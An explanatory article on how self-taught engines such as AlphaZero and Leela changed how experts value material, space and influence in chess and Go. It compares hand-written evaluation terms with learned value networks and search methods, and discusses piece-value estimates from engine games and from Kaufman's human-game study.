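# What self-taught chess and Go engines changed in how experts value space and material

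## What chess and Go players counted before self-taught engines

Chess and Go are board games for two players with no dice and no hidden cards, so a perfect player could in principle work out the right result of any position. Nobody can do that at the board. Human players look some moves ahead and then judge what they see, and over centuries they built up rules of thumb for the judging. Chess players add up the pieces each side has left. Go players weigh the points a side has safely enclosed against the looser effect of its stones on the open board. For decades programmers wrote rules of this kind into chess engines, the programs that play the game. In 2017 the London company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, for Go, and then AlphaZero, for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Both learned by self-play, that is, only from games against themselves, starting from the bare rules. They beat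 the strongest earlier programs and often chose moves that a teacher would have marked as mistakes. (AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had begun by imitating human games, so it was self-taught only in part.)

### Chess and the value of the pieces

A chessboard has 64 squares. Each side starts with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns, and wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. Rooks move any distance along rows and columns, bishops move any distance along diagonals, and the queen can do either. The knight jumps in an L shape, two squares one way and one to the side. Pawns advance, usually one square at a time, and capture diagonally. A pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes another piece, nearly always a queen. Many games between strong players end in a draw.

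A side that captures more than it loses usually wins, if only because an extra pawn can become a queen. To judge trades, beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The king has no number because losing it loses the game. A side's material is the total value of its pieces and pawns. A player who gives up a rook for a knight or bishop has "lost the exchange", a loss of two points on this scale.

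The 1-3-3-5-9 scale for pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen is fairly recent. *The Value of the Chess Pieces*, by the chess historian Edward Winter, gathers two centuries of attempts at a scale and draws heavily on research by another historian, Robert John McCrary. In 1805 the English writer Peter Pratt gave two scales that differ widely. An 1817 edition of a classic book by the French master Philidor included a third, apparently also Pratt's, which followed forty pages of mathematics and gave values to two decimal places. Howard Staunton, the leading English player of the 1840s, and Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, both reprinted those values. By the 1930s, in McCrary's account, a single scale was going out of favour, and players such as José Raúl Capablanca and Siegbert Tarrasch preferred to discuss exchanges case by case. In 1942 the American grandmaster Reuben Fine printed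 1-3-3-5-9 in *Chess the Easy Way*, and McCrary thinks Fine may have invented it. Fine offered it only for rough calculation and put a more accurate list of equivalent trades on the next page.

Here are some of the scales with the pawn set to 1 (Pratt's 1805 figures and those of Emanuel Lasker, world champion at the time, used other units):

| Scale | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
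| Pratt, 1805, first | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 14 |
| Pratt, 1805, second | 4.6 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Pratt, 1817 | 3.05 | 3.50 | 5.48 | 9.94 |
| Meyer, 1882 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Lasker, 1905 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 | 7.8 |
| Fine, 1942 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Some of the spread in piece values comes from using the pawn as the unit. A pawn is weak but may become a queen, so its value depends on how much weight one gives that chance. An English guide of 1818, also in Winter's collection, rated the queen at 95 and the pawn at 8 for attack and defence alone, but put the pawn at 15 when it included the chance of promotion. The queen is worth about twelve pawns by the first count and about six by the second. Engines still usually report their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

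H. M. Taylor tried to derive the values in 1876, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Point Value*. He took a piece's worth as proportional to the number of squares it controls, averaged over every square it might stand on. *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (Steven Pav, 2025) gives the averages on an empty board as 5.25 squares for a knight, 8.75 for a bishop, 14 for a rook and 22.75 for a queen, a ratio of 3 to 5 to 8 to 13. This overvalues the long-range pieces, presumably because pawns block their lines on real boards. A refinement counts only the squares from which a piece could check the king without standing next to it, where the king could take it. The statistician I. J. Good reported the resulting values as 12, 14, 22 and 40, and praised them but called the refinement artificial. A fresh count gives 12, 13, 24 and 37. Good's figures look like Pratt's 1817 scale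 multiplied by four.

The textbook values rest mainly on experience. Lasker said his numbers "come nearest to express my experience in hard fought games". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, still adopted 1-3-3-5-9 in his 1949 paper on programming a computer to play chess, and material balance usually became the most influential term in an engine's evaluation.

### What the count leaves out

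Two sides with equal material can have very unequal positions, and chess teachers use several terms to describe the difference. The centre means the four squares in the middle of the board and, more loosely, those around them. Pieces there can reach either wing quickly and attack more squares. A knight, for example, attacks eight squares from the centre but only two from a corner. Mobility is the number of useful squares a side's pieces can reach. Space is the area a side controls and can safely use, usually behind its advanced pawns. When a player is short of space, their pieces get in each other's way. King safety depends mostly on the pawns in front of the king and how many enemy pieces can get near it. Players call lasting advantages like these compensation when they make up for missing material.

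Strong players never treated piece values as fixed. Donald Walker's *Games and Sports* (1837), which McCrary brought to Winter's collection, gives a scale much like the modern one, but only for setting the odds when a stronger player starts without a piece. Walker wrote that during play the values "must depend greatly on situation", and that the queen loses some of her relative value towards the end, when the rooks have a clearer board.

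A common beginner's mistake shows that an equal point count can be misleading. Early in the game, White's knight captures the pawn on f7, next to Black's castled king. Black's rook takes the knight, White's bishop takes the rook, and the king takes the bishop. White has given up a knight and a bishop, worth 6 points, for a rook and a pawn, also worth 6. Experienced players know that White has done badly, because the knight and bishop were already active, whereas White's rooks will stay behind their own pawns for another ten or fifteen moves.

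Players also disagreed about the centre long before computers played chess. Steinitz and Tarrasch taught the classical approach of occupying it with pawns. In the 1920s the hypermoderns, among them Aron Nimzowitsch and Richard Réti, argued that a player could take too much space. They proposed letting the opponent build a broad row of pawns in the centre, controlling it from a distance with pieces, and then attacking the pawns. In the Grünfeld Defence, which Ernst Grünfeld introduced in 1922, Black allows White pawns on d4 and e4, the ideal of the older books, then attacks d4 with a bishop on the long diagonal, a pawn and a knight. It is still a main opening at the highest level.

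Some players also questioned the usual values of material. In the 1953 Candidates tournament in Zurich, which chose the world champion's challenger, Tigran Petrosian had Black against the American Samuel Reshevsky. White had two strong pawns side by side in the centre, ready to advance. On move 25 Petrosian put a rook where White's bishop could take it, with no tactic to win it back. This was a positional exchange sacrifice, which gives up a rook for a knight or bishop with no immediate attack in return. Petrosian wanted the time and the route to bring a knight to d5, directly in front of the pawns, where no White pawn could chase it away. Reshevsky took the rook, made no progress, later gave the exchange back, and the game was drawn. Petrosian became world champion ten years later, and this kind of sacrifice became a recognised technique.

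The Petrosian game shows that a grandmaster of the 1950s could value a blockading knight above two points of material. But annotators have celebrated the move for seventy years, which suggests that few players would have considered it. The game is therefore weak evidence of how readily players made such exceptions.

### Go: stones, territory and influence

Go has simpler rules than chess and a much larger board. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. *How to Play Go*, an introduction from the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's Go association, sets out the basic rules. A stone never moves once placed, but the opponent captures and removes it if enemy stones occupy every point next to it along the lines. Stones that touch along the lines are captured together. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, can never be captured because,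 the Nihon Ki-in explains, players may not place a stone where it would have no breathing space, so the attacker cannot fill either eye.

In Go, players aim to surround empty points, called territory. Under Japanese scoring, each player also places captured stones in the opponent's territory, so each captured stone lowers the opponent's score by one point. In the Nihon Ki-in's worked example, Black wins by 90 points to 85. Moving first gives Black an advantage, so in modern games White receives extra points, called komi, often 6.5 or 7.5.

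All Go stones have equal power, and one does more than another only by standing in a better place, so Go players don't face the chess player's choice between valuable pieces and room for less valuable ones. They choose between points that are already secure and influence, which is the effect of stones on the open board around them before anyone owns territory there. A strong wall or group without weaknesses has thickness. It may enclose no points, but enemy stones that come near it are in trouble, and its owner gains points later by attacking them. The British Go Association's *Meanings of some Japanese Go Terms* defines the related word moyo as a large potential territory, meaning one that is not yet secure.

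Players usually open in the corners, spread along the sides and come to the centre last, because points near the edge take fewer stones to enclose. A solid wall around a block of three by four points takes 8 stones in a corner, where the board's edges close off two sides, 12 on a side and 18 in the middle. Corner fights have been studied so heavily that there are hundreds of joseki, set sequences that leave both sides about equally well off. Very often the fair result is a trade, in which one player gets the corner points and the other gets a wall facing outwards. In one important case, a player has a stone on the 4-4 point, where the fourth lines from the two edges cross. The opponent can play inside it, at the 3-3 point, and live in the corner while the first player builds a wall. This 3-3 invasion was a normal move late in the opening, but most professionals thought it poor near the start,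 because the first player gave up too little for the wall.

Go players also weigh how far from the edge to play. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) gives the saying they learn: the fourth line brings influence, the third line brings territory, and on the second line there is "only defeat". An extreme case illustrates the arithmetic. A contributor to the Go forum thread *Hypothetical game* imagined Black walling off the entire edge of the board while White, one line further in, walls off the entire centre, and asked how far from the edge Black's wall must be to win. With Black's wall on the second line, White leads 169 to 72. On the third line, Black leads 136 to 121 and wins by 8.5 points after a komi of 6.5. On the fourth, Black leads 192 to 81.

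The jump between the second line and the third is very large, and the two kinds of profit come close to balancing on the third and fourth lines. The forum's calculation somewhat overstates the value of the edge, since Black's third-line wall uses 56 stones and White's fourth-line wall only 48, and nobody gets eight free moves in a real game. Nobody gets the whole centre unchallenged either. The calculation does explain why generations of players considered it shameful to crawl along the second line, where each stone gains about a point and pushes the opponent's wall one step further along the line above.

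Go teaching was less rigid than its individual proverbs suggest. According to one, a player who has lost all four corners has lost the game, but according to another, so has a player who has secured all four. An opening guide from the British Go Association describes the third and fourth lines together as a way of balancing "actual gain and potential power". Pandanet's *How to surround territory*, a beginners' course from a Go server, recommends both sketching out a wide area and firmly taking a smaller one. In the 1930s Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen led a Japanese movement comparable to the hypermoderns in chess. Known as shin fuseki, "new opening", it held that the old order of corner, side and centre undervalued the centre. Its followers sometimes put their first stone on the centre point. After a few years of radical experiment, professionals kept some of the movement's ideas and dropped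 the rest.

### Were the rules too rigid?

According to the popular story about self-taught engines, these human rules were too rigid. Chess players supposedly held on to material when activity and space were worth more, and Go players supposedly refused good moves because they went against a proverb or a joseki book. Baker and Fan made the Go claim strongly in 2017, crediting AlphaGo with a "lack of preconceptions" and writing that players were re-evaluating centuries of inherited knowledge. Their account is informed, since Fan Hui is a professional who had lost a match to AlphaGo, but DeepMind published it on its own site to promote a forthcoming event with the program.

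As the history above shows, chess players already knew that a rook is not always better than a knight, and Go players knew that neither walls nor corners are always better. A claim worth testing is that experts misjudged how much one was worth against the other in certain kinds of position, or knew the exceptions but used them too rarely.

Even that version combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is what the engines do. Their games and evaluations can settle this, though a surprising sacrifice may result more from the engine's search through future moves than from a general preference for activity. The second is what their networks represent. A network could encode an accurate material count even if the engine gives material away, and only measurements on the network can show whether it does. The third is what humans learned. Professionals may copy an engine's opening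 move without sharing the evaluation behind it, or absorb an idea that was already in their books, so the evidence has to come from how people played and what they taught before and after the engines arrived.

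## How a hand-written evaluation differs from a learned one

No engine can search an ordinary middlegame position to the end of the game, so every engine needs an evaluation function, which turns a position into a number showing which side stands better. Programmers wrote the older functions by hand, while AlphaZero learned its own from the results of its games. The two methods can give very different numbers for the same position, especially when one side has less material but more active pieces.

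### Stockfish 8 as a list of terms

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers maintain. Version 8, from 2016, is the one AlphaZero beat in 2017, and researchers still use it for comparison because each part of its evaluation has a name that a chess player would recognise. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe the parts roughly as follows:

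| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | A preset value for each piece, different in the middlegame and the endgame |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight |
| Pawns | Pawn structure, with isolated, doubled, blocked and connected pawns |
| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens | Good and bad posts, such as a rook on a column without pawns |
| Mobility | The number of squares the pieces attack |
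| King safety | Enemy pieces attacking squares near the king, and the pawns sheltering it |
| Threats | Undefended pieces, and pawns that can safely advance to attack something bigger |
| Passed pawns | Pawns with a clear run to promotion, worth more the further they have gone |
| Space | Safe squares in the side's own part of the centre |

The program works out each term for White, subtracts the same term for Black and adds up the differences. A fragment of Stockfish's middlegame code that the University of Vermont reproduces is just a running total of this kind. There is a second set of values for the endgame, and the engine blends the two totals according to how far the game has gone. In symbols, the evaluation is

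v = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is a feature of the position and each w is its weight. Programmers chose the features. They set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced AlphaZero. The weights are fixed numbers. In a 2022 copy of the source code on Hugging Face, for instance, the king-attack weights are 76 for a knight, 46 for a bishop, 45 for a rook and 14 for a queen.

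According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish calculates its space term from the twelve squares where the four central files (columns c to f) cross a side's second, third and fourth ranks (rows). It counts the squares that are safe for the side's knights and bishops, counting a square twice if it is behind one of the side's own pawns. It then multiplies the count by a weight that depends on the number of pieces the side still has minus the number of open files (files without pawns).

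If White has pawns on c2, d4, e4 and f2, Black has pawns on c7, d6, e6 and f7, and a square is unsafe only when an enemy pawn attacks it, White's space count is 12 and Black's is 6. Four of White's twelve squares hold pawns. Of the other eight, the four behind the d- and e-pawns count twice and the rest count once. White's centre pawns attack c5, d5, e5 and f5, so Black is left with d7 and e7, which count twice, and c6 and f6, which count once.

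The weight makes space worth more when more pieces are on the board, which matches the usual advice to exchange pieces when short of room. The space term counts only twelve squares, so a White pawn on h6 that shuts in the Black king adds nothing to it, though the pawn may add to the king-safety score.

### Why a sum limits compensation

If White is a knight down, the material term is about minus three pawns, so the other terms must add up to more than three pawns for the total to favour White. Each of those terms has a limited range, and the programmers tuned the weights to work across a huge variety of positions, in most of which better mobility is worth a fraction of a pawn. In rare positions, Black's pieces are so badly shut in that the extra knight hardly matters. A mobility weight large enough to evaluate those positions correctly would make the engine give up knights for mobility in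 many others where it's a bad idea.

One problem with a hand-written evaluation is that advantages strengthen each other, but a plain sum scores them separately. An exposed king matters more when its defenders are shut in and can't reach it. Programmers wrote extra terms for some combinations. For example, the king-safety term takes several factors together, and the imbalance term scores pairs of pieces, as the Lichess forum discussion *Value of pieces* explains. But somebody has to think of each combination in advance and find a formula for it.

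Search makes up for much of the crudeness of a hand-written formula. Stockfish applies the formula only at the end of the lines it examines, after a further search has played out any pending captures and checks. If a sacrifice wins the material back within that distance, the engine will usually find it. Search helps less when the compensation lasts longer than it can reach, as in Petrosian's exchange sacrifice against Reshevsky.

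### What AlphaZero learns from

AlphaZero evaluates positions with a neural network instead of a list of hand-written terms. The network receives the board as a stack of 8-by-8 grids. Each side has one grid per type of piece, marking where those pieces stand, and further grids give the preceding seven positions, castling rights, repetitions and move counts. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is a single number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game.

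Training starts with random weights in the network, so the first games are little better than random play. The program plays both sides and runs 800 simulations of its search for each move. At the end, the rules of chess supply the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

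The first part is the squared error of the predicted result. The middle part shrinks as the move probabilities p approach π, the shares of the search that went to each move, so the network learns to predict immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find. The last part is a small penalty on large weights θ. The updated network then plays slightly better games, which become the next round of training data. In the chess run that Silver and colleagues report, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated 44 million games in nine hours.

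The squared error determines what v means. Suppose that positions of a certain kind lead to a win with probability W, a draw with probability D and a loss with probability L. The average squared error is then W(1 − v)² + Dv² + L(1 + v)², which is smallest when v = W − L. Moving this to a scale from 0 to 1 gives W + D/2, the expected score. AlphaGo Zero could treat its value simply as a chance of winning, because a komi with a half point in it rules out draws. (Later Go engines such as KataGo also predict the margin in points.)

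This procedure includes no preset piece values, so the program learns what material is worth from game results. It is given the rules, including how a queen moves and when the game ends, and the input grids mark where the queen stands. If the side without a queen loses nearly every game, training lowers v for positions where the queen is missing. If players who are a pawn short in some structure score as well as players who aren't, training does not lower v for the missing pawn, because the program has no fixed pawn value to subtract.

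However, those results come from AlphaZero's own games. An extra pawn is worth more to a player who knows how to win with it, so the learned values describe chess between two copies of the program. An early misjudgement could also reinforce itself. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, the program resigned most games once its expected score fell to 5% or less, which would record a loss even if that estimate was too pessimistic. It played the remaining fifth of the games to the end, so it could still learn that it had misjudged some positions as hopeless.

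### A pawn ahead and a pawn behind

Two invented positions show how hand-written and learned evaluations can disagree. In the quiet one, White is a pawn ahead, but most pieces are off the board and the extra pawn is hard to use. In the active one, White is a pawn behind, but Black's king is exposed and several Black pieces are still on their starting squares. All numbers are illustrative.

| | Quiet, a pawn ahead | Active, a pawn behind |
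|---|---|---|
| Material | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mobility | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| Space | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| King safety | 0.00 | +0.40 |
| **Hand-written sum** | **+1.00** | **−0.15** |
| Win / draw / loss | 20% / 78% / 2% | 45% / 35% / 20% |
| Value v = W − L | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| **Expected score W + D/2** | **0.59** | **0.625** |

The sum favors the quiet position by 1.15 pawns. The expected score favors the active one by 0.035, or 3.5 points per hundred games. If the percentages are right, the formula counts each advantage correctly but gives the wrong combined value. A programmer could raise the king-safety weight until the sum also favored the active position, but would then have to check how the change affected the evaluation of other positions. A value network can also be wrong about either position, but its errors aren't limited to those a fixed sum of human concepts would make.

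The expected score loses some information too. A position with 25% wins, 75% draws and no losses also comes to 0.625, and a player who needs only a draw would much prefer it. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains how that project handled the problem. Leela is an open-source engine that volunteers built on AlphaZero's published method, since DeepMind never released the program. Since July 2019, its networks have predicted the three probabilities separately.

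### Averaging against the best line

AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 also differed in how they searched. Stockfish uses minimax, which, according to the Stockfish FAQ, assumes that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest. The score at the top of the search tree is therefore the evaluation of a single position at the end of the best line for both sides. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the result, and many other shortcuts drop or shorten branches that only look poor.

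AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position to a new one, evaluates it with the network, and adds the result to the average of every move along the way. At each step it chooses the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the move's average value so far. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, give the other part as

U = C · P · √N / (1 + n)

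Here P is the probability the policy gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and C is a slowly growing factor. The search tries moves with a high P early and returns often to moves that keep doing well.

Suppose a White move allows three replies, after which White's expected score is 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Minimax gives the move 0.1, since Black will choose the last reply. A tree search that averages over its visits gives the move 0.20 if it has visited the replies 10, 10 and 80 times, and the average moves towards 0.1 as more visits go to the best reply. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging suits a neural network because a network sometimes gives a badly wrong value. Minimax carries the largest error to the top of the tree, whereas errors in an average tend to cancel. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second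 against Stockfish's 70 million, so it depended heavily on its policy to choose the right ones.

That selectiveness can make Leela miss a win, as Maharaj and colleagues found with Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position from the 1970s where White can force checkmate in 15 moves but must give up a knight on the way. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the mate. It spent 92.5% of them on a capture, to which its policy had given about twice the probability of the correct first move. Stockfish 14 found the mate but took 24 minutes on an ordinary processor, probably because it tries moves in an order that favours keeping material and searches those late in the order less deeply. Once the correct first move had been played, however, Leela needed 5.5 million positions to find the mate and Stockfish needed around 500 million. The order in which an engine tries moves can therefore be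 biased towards material, regardless of its evaluation function.

### NNUE, the small network inside Stockfish

The AlphaZero paper presented learned evaluation and averaging search as a natural pair, but Stockfish's developers adopted learned evaluation and kept their alpha-beta search. In August 2020 they added an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), which the programmer Nasu had devised for shogi in 2018. The network is small, and its inputs are basic facts such as "Black has a king on g8 and a queen on d8". A move changes only a few of these facts, so the engine can update the evaluation without recalculating the whole network. This makes NNUE fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. It was about half as fast as the hand-written formula, but its better evaluations more than made up for the lost speed, and Stockfish 12 used it by default.

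The early NNUE was not self-taught. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that its developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. Maharaj and colleagues say these evaluations came from Stockfish's hand-written function. The network learned to predict, without searching, the score the old formula would give after looking some moves ahead, so it still indirectly contained the human piece values.

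Stockfish's developers later turned to Leela for training data. Stockfish 14, released in 2021, was the first result of a collaboration between the two teams. In 2023 the developers removed the hand-written evaluation formula altogether. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, used more than 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data, and for the current release, Stockfish 19, the developers had a strong Leela network rescore hundreds of billions of positions. Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, now gets much of its evaluation from a project that began as a copy of AlphaZero.

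Stockfish still wins the main engine tournaments, and by 2024 it had finished first in the main league of the Top Chess Engine Championship nine times in a row. According to the Stockfish project, Leela was the challenger in most of the 2023 finals. Leela long ago became stronger than AlphaZero, and its newer networks use transformers. The leading engine therefore combines a learned evaluation with the older kind of search, and the results since 2017 support learned evaluation much more clearly than averaging.

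### What +1.00 means now

On the traditional centipawn scale, +1.00 meant an advantage worth one pawn. An older formula, from the Chess Programming Wiki's *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*, converts a material advantage into an expected score using a logistic curve fitted to game results. With the formula's constant of 4, a side one pawn up scores about 64%.

A learned evaluation has no natural pawn in it, and in December 2022 the developers gave up the old unit. Since Stockfish 15.1, an evaluation of +1.00 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. They refit the scale from time to time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records an update of 1 September 2026, which used about two million games that Stockfish played against itself. Its constants imply that the chance of winning at a displayed score of x is close to 1/(1 + e^((1 − x)/0.2)),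 and the chance of losing is the same expression with −x in place of x. With about 20 of the 78 points of material gone from the board, say the queens and one pawn each, the results are:

| Displayed score | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.50 |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | under 0.1% | 0.54 |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 0.75 |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | under 0.1% | 0.96 |
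| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 1.00 |

The first half-point on this scale hardly affects the result, but the next full point, from +0.50 to +1.50, decides it. The September update also changed the scores users see but not the engine's moves, so a position that had shown +0.78 now shows about +1.00. Scores from different years are therefore not directly comparable. A score of +1.00 also doesn't mean "a pawn up", since a side can score +0.20 with an extra pawn or +1.00 with one pawn fewer.

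The percentages also come from games Stockfish played against itself, with a minute per game and a little extra per move. People are far less likely to hold a worse position or win a better one. The curve also varies among people. Lichess bases its conversion on games by players rated around 2300. The Lichess post *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* argues that this conversion underestimates how often grandmasters win good positions in slow games, and fits a separate curve for them.

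## What learned evaluations say the pieces are worth

A value network gives one number for a whole position rather than a separate value for each piece, so anyone who wants piece values has to estimate them. One way is to fit a simple formula to the results of many games. Another is to remove a piece and measure how much the evaluation changes. The two methods disagree most about rooks and queens.

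The best-known estimate comes from DeepMind's *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), co-authored by the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The team trained AlphaZero on ordinary chess and on nine versions with altered rules to find out which rule changes would make good games. They published piece values to give human players a starting point.

### Fitting piece values to AlphaZero's games

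AlphaZero played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. Left alone it would have played much the same game every time, so the researchers chose the first 20 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) partly at random, favouring the moves that the search had visited most. For positions from these games they counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the side to move had than its opponent. A side with an extra rook and one knight fewer has a rook difference of 1, a knight difference of −1 and zeros elsewhere. The model predicts the result from these differences alone:

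g = tanh(w₀ + w_P·d_P + w_N·d_N + w_B·d_B + w_R·d_R + w_Q·d_Q)

Each d is a difference in piece counts, each w is a weight, and w₀ accounts for the benefit of having the move. The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so a huge material lead counts as a near-certain win but never as more than a win. The researchers chose the weights that minimized the average of (z − g)², where z is again the game's result, and then divided every weight by the pawn's.

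In ordinary chess, the learned values are 1 for the pawn, 3.05 for the knight, 3.33 for the bishop, 5.63 for the rook and 9.5 for the queen. These are close to the values taught to beginners, and closer to Pratt's scale of 1817 than to Fine's.

Tomašev and colleagues published only the ratios between piece weights, but an invented pawn weight of 0.2 shows how the model behaves. Being a pawn up gives tanh(0.2), or about 0.20, which is an expected score of 0.60. Being a knight up gives tanh(0.61), or 0.54, and an expected score of 0.77. Being a queen up gives an expected score of 0.98. The queen counts as 9.5 pawns in the formula but adds only about five times as much to the expected score as one pawn does, because the score cannot exceed 1. This is the same logistic curve that older engines used to turn centipawns into expected scores, since (1 + tanh x)/2 equals 1/(1 + e^(−2x)).

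The fit predicts game results without using the network's own output v, so its weights describe how games between two copies of AlphaZero turn out. (McGrath and colleagues later fitted similar weights to the network's output at successive stages of training.) Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as a gold standard, since the sample doesn't cover the variety of human play and AlphaZero's games run longer than human ones. AlphaZero also has no incentive to win quickly, so some of the positions probably come from games that were already decided.

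### Changing what a pawn can do

Changing the rules shows where the values come from. In Torpedo chess, a pawn may advance one or two squares from anywhere on the board, and not only on its first move. In Pawn-sideways chess, a pawn may also step one square to the left or right. The researchers trained a new AlphaZero from scratch for each variant and repeated the fit:

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
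|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Pawns never move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate (no legal move, no check) wins instead of drawing | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can also move backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo: two squares from the second or third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.3 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
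| Pawn-sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The knight moves the same way under every set of rules here, but its value falls from 3.05 to 1.8 because values are measured in pawns and the pawn has become stronger. Measured against a knight, a Torpedo pawn is worth about a third more than an ordinary one, and a Pawn-sideways pawn about 70% more. AlphaZero used the new moves frequently. A pawn promoted with a two-square jump in 28.7% of the Torpedo games, and sideways pawn moves made up 11.4% of all moves in Pawn-sideways chess, where AlphaZero often traded a knight or bishop for two pawns.

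This is good evidence that the values follow largely from mobility. Nobody told AlphaZero that pawns are worth more when they can move sideways, and there was no human tradition for it to copy. Mobility doesn't explain the whole table, though. If pawns lose their two-square first move, the other pieces should be worth more pawns, but the knight, bishop and rook all come out slightly lower. The rook also drops to 4.76 when stalemate counts as a win, almost as far as in Semi-torpedo, though no piece moves differently. Perhaps an extra pawn wins more endgames once the defender can't escape by stalemate. The table has no margins of error, so some of the smaller shifts may be noise.

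Pav estimated from human games that most pieces have negative values in Antichess, where players must capture whenever they can and win by getting rid of all their pieces.

### What the exchange costs

By AlphaZero's average piece values, a player who gives up a rook for a knight loses 2.58 pawns (5.63 − 3.05), and one who gives up a rook for a bishop loses 2.30. The textbook loss is 2 in both cases. If the player gets a knight and a pawn for the rook, the loss is 1 by the textbook values and 1.58 by AlphaZero's. With a knight and two pawns, the trade is even by the textbook values, but the player is still more than half a pawn behind by AlphaZero's. With the invented pawn weight of 0.2, a player who gets only a knight for the rook expects to score about 26%.

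Anyone who applied these values literally would sacrifice the exchange less often than a textbook player. A low average value for the rook therefore cannot explain the material sacrifices AlphaZero became famous for.

The value of a piece in a particular position can be far from its average. Suppose giving up a rook for a knight loses the equivalent of 3 pawns in nine positions out of ten. In the tenth, the rook is shut in behind its own pawns and the knight is the opponent's key defender, so the trade gains the equivalent of 1.2 pawns. The average loss is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 2.58 pawns, the same as in AlphaZero's games. An engine that evaluated all ten positions correctly would still make the sacrifice in the tenth.

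### Values that depend on the other pieces

Strong players had found some of this variation in human games two decades earlier. In 1999 the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman published a study in the magazine *Chess Life* that drew on about 925,000 games. He kept the nearly 300,000 in which both players were rated at least 2300, roughly master strength, and searched them for imbalances such as a rook against a knight. For each imbalance he recorded how much better or worse the players did than their ratings predicted, because raw scores would mislead if stronger players more often had one side of it. He counted an imbalance only if it lasted three full moves, which excluded cases where a piece was about to be recaptured.

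His basic values were 1 for a pawn, 3¼ for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9¾ for a queen, plus half a pawn for having both bishops. A single bishop and a single knight were equal to within a fiftieth of a pawn. He suspected that two bishops are worth extra because one moves only on light squares and the other only on dark ones, so they can never duplicate each other's work.

The cost of the exchange varied a great deal with what else was on the board:

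| Queens and rooks | Cost of the exchange, in pawns | Cost if the side without the rook has both bishops |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1¾ | 1.15 |
| None traded off | 1½ | 1 |
| Queens and one pair of rooks gone | slightly over 2 | about 1½ |

Kaufman argued that a rook is worth less when its side also has a queen and another rook, because the pieces are partly redundant. Rooks need files without pawns, and a game may offer only one. More pawns on the board also make a rook worth less. He applied this to a 1994 game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, gave up a rook for a knight against Alexei Shirov with only positional compensation. Like most masters, Kaufman had doubted that the compensation was worth nearly two pawns. But the queens and the other rooks were still on the board and only two pawns were gone, so by Kaufman's own figures Kasparov had given up the equivalent of about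 1¼ pawns, and the sacrifice looked reasonable.

In a 2021 book, after years of work with chess engines, Kaufman gave separate piece values for positions with and without queens. With both queens on the board, an average pawn is worth 0.8, a knight 3.2 and a side's second rook 4.5. Without queens, the values are 1.0, 3.2 and 5.0. A knight is therefore worth four pawns with queens on the board and 3.2 without. Giving up one of two rooks for a knight loses the equivalent of about 1.6 pawns with queens and 1.8 without.

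Trading a knight and a bishop for a rook and a pawn on f7 is a beginner's mistake, but fixed piece values don't show it. Textbook values make the trade even, and AlphaZero's averages put White a quarter of a pawn ahead, 6.63 to 6.38. In Kaufman's data, a knight and a bishop balance a rook and 1½ pawns. He raises that to two pawns because Black still has both bishops, and adds another quarter because the players haven't traded queens or a pair of rooks. White gets only one pawn with the rook, so by his count White is 1¼ pawns behind. Kaufman, a grandmaster, is a much weaker player than AlphaZero, but his rules give a better assessment here because they adjust for the other pieces on the board, while the averages stay the same in every position.

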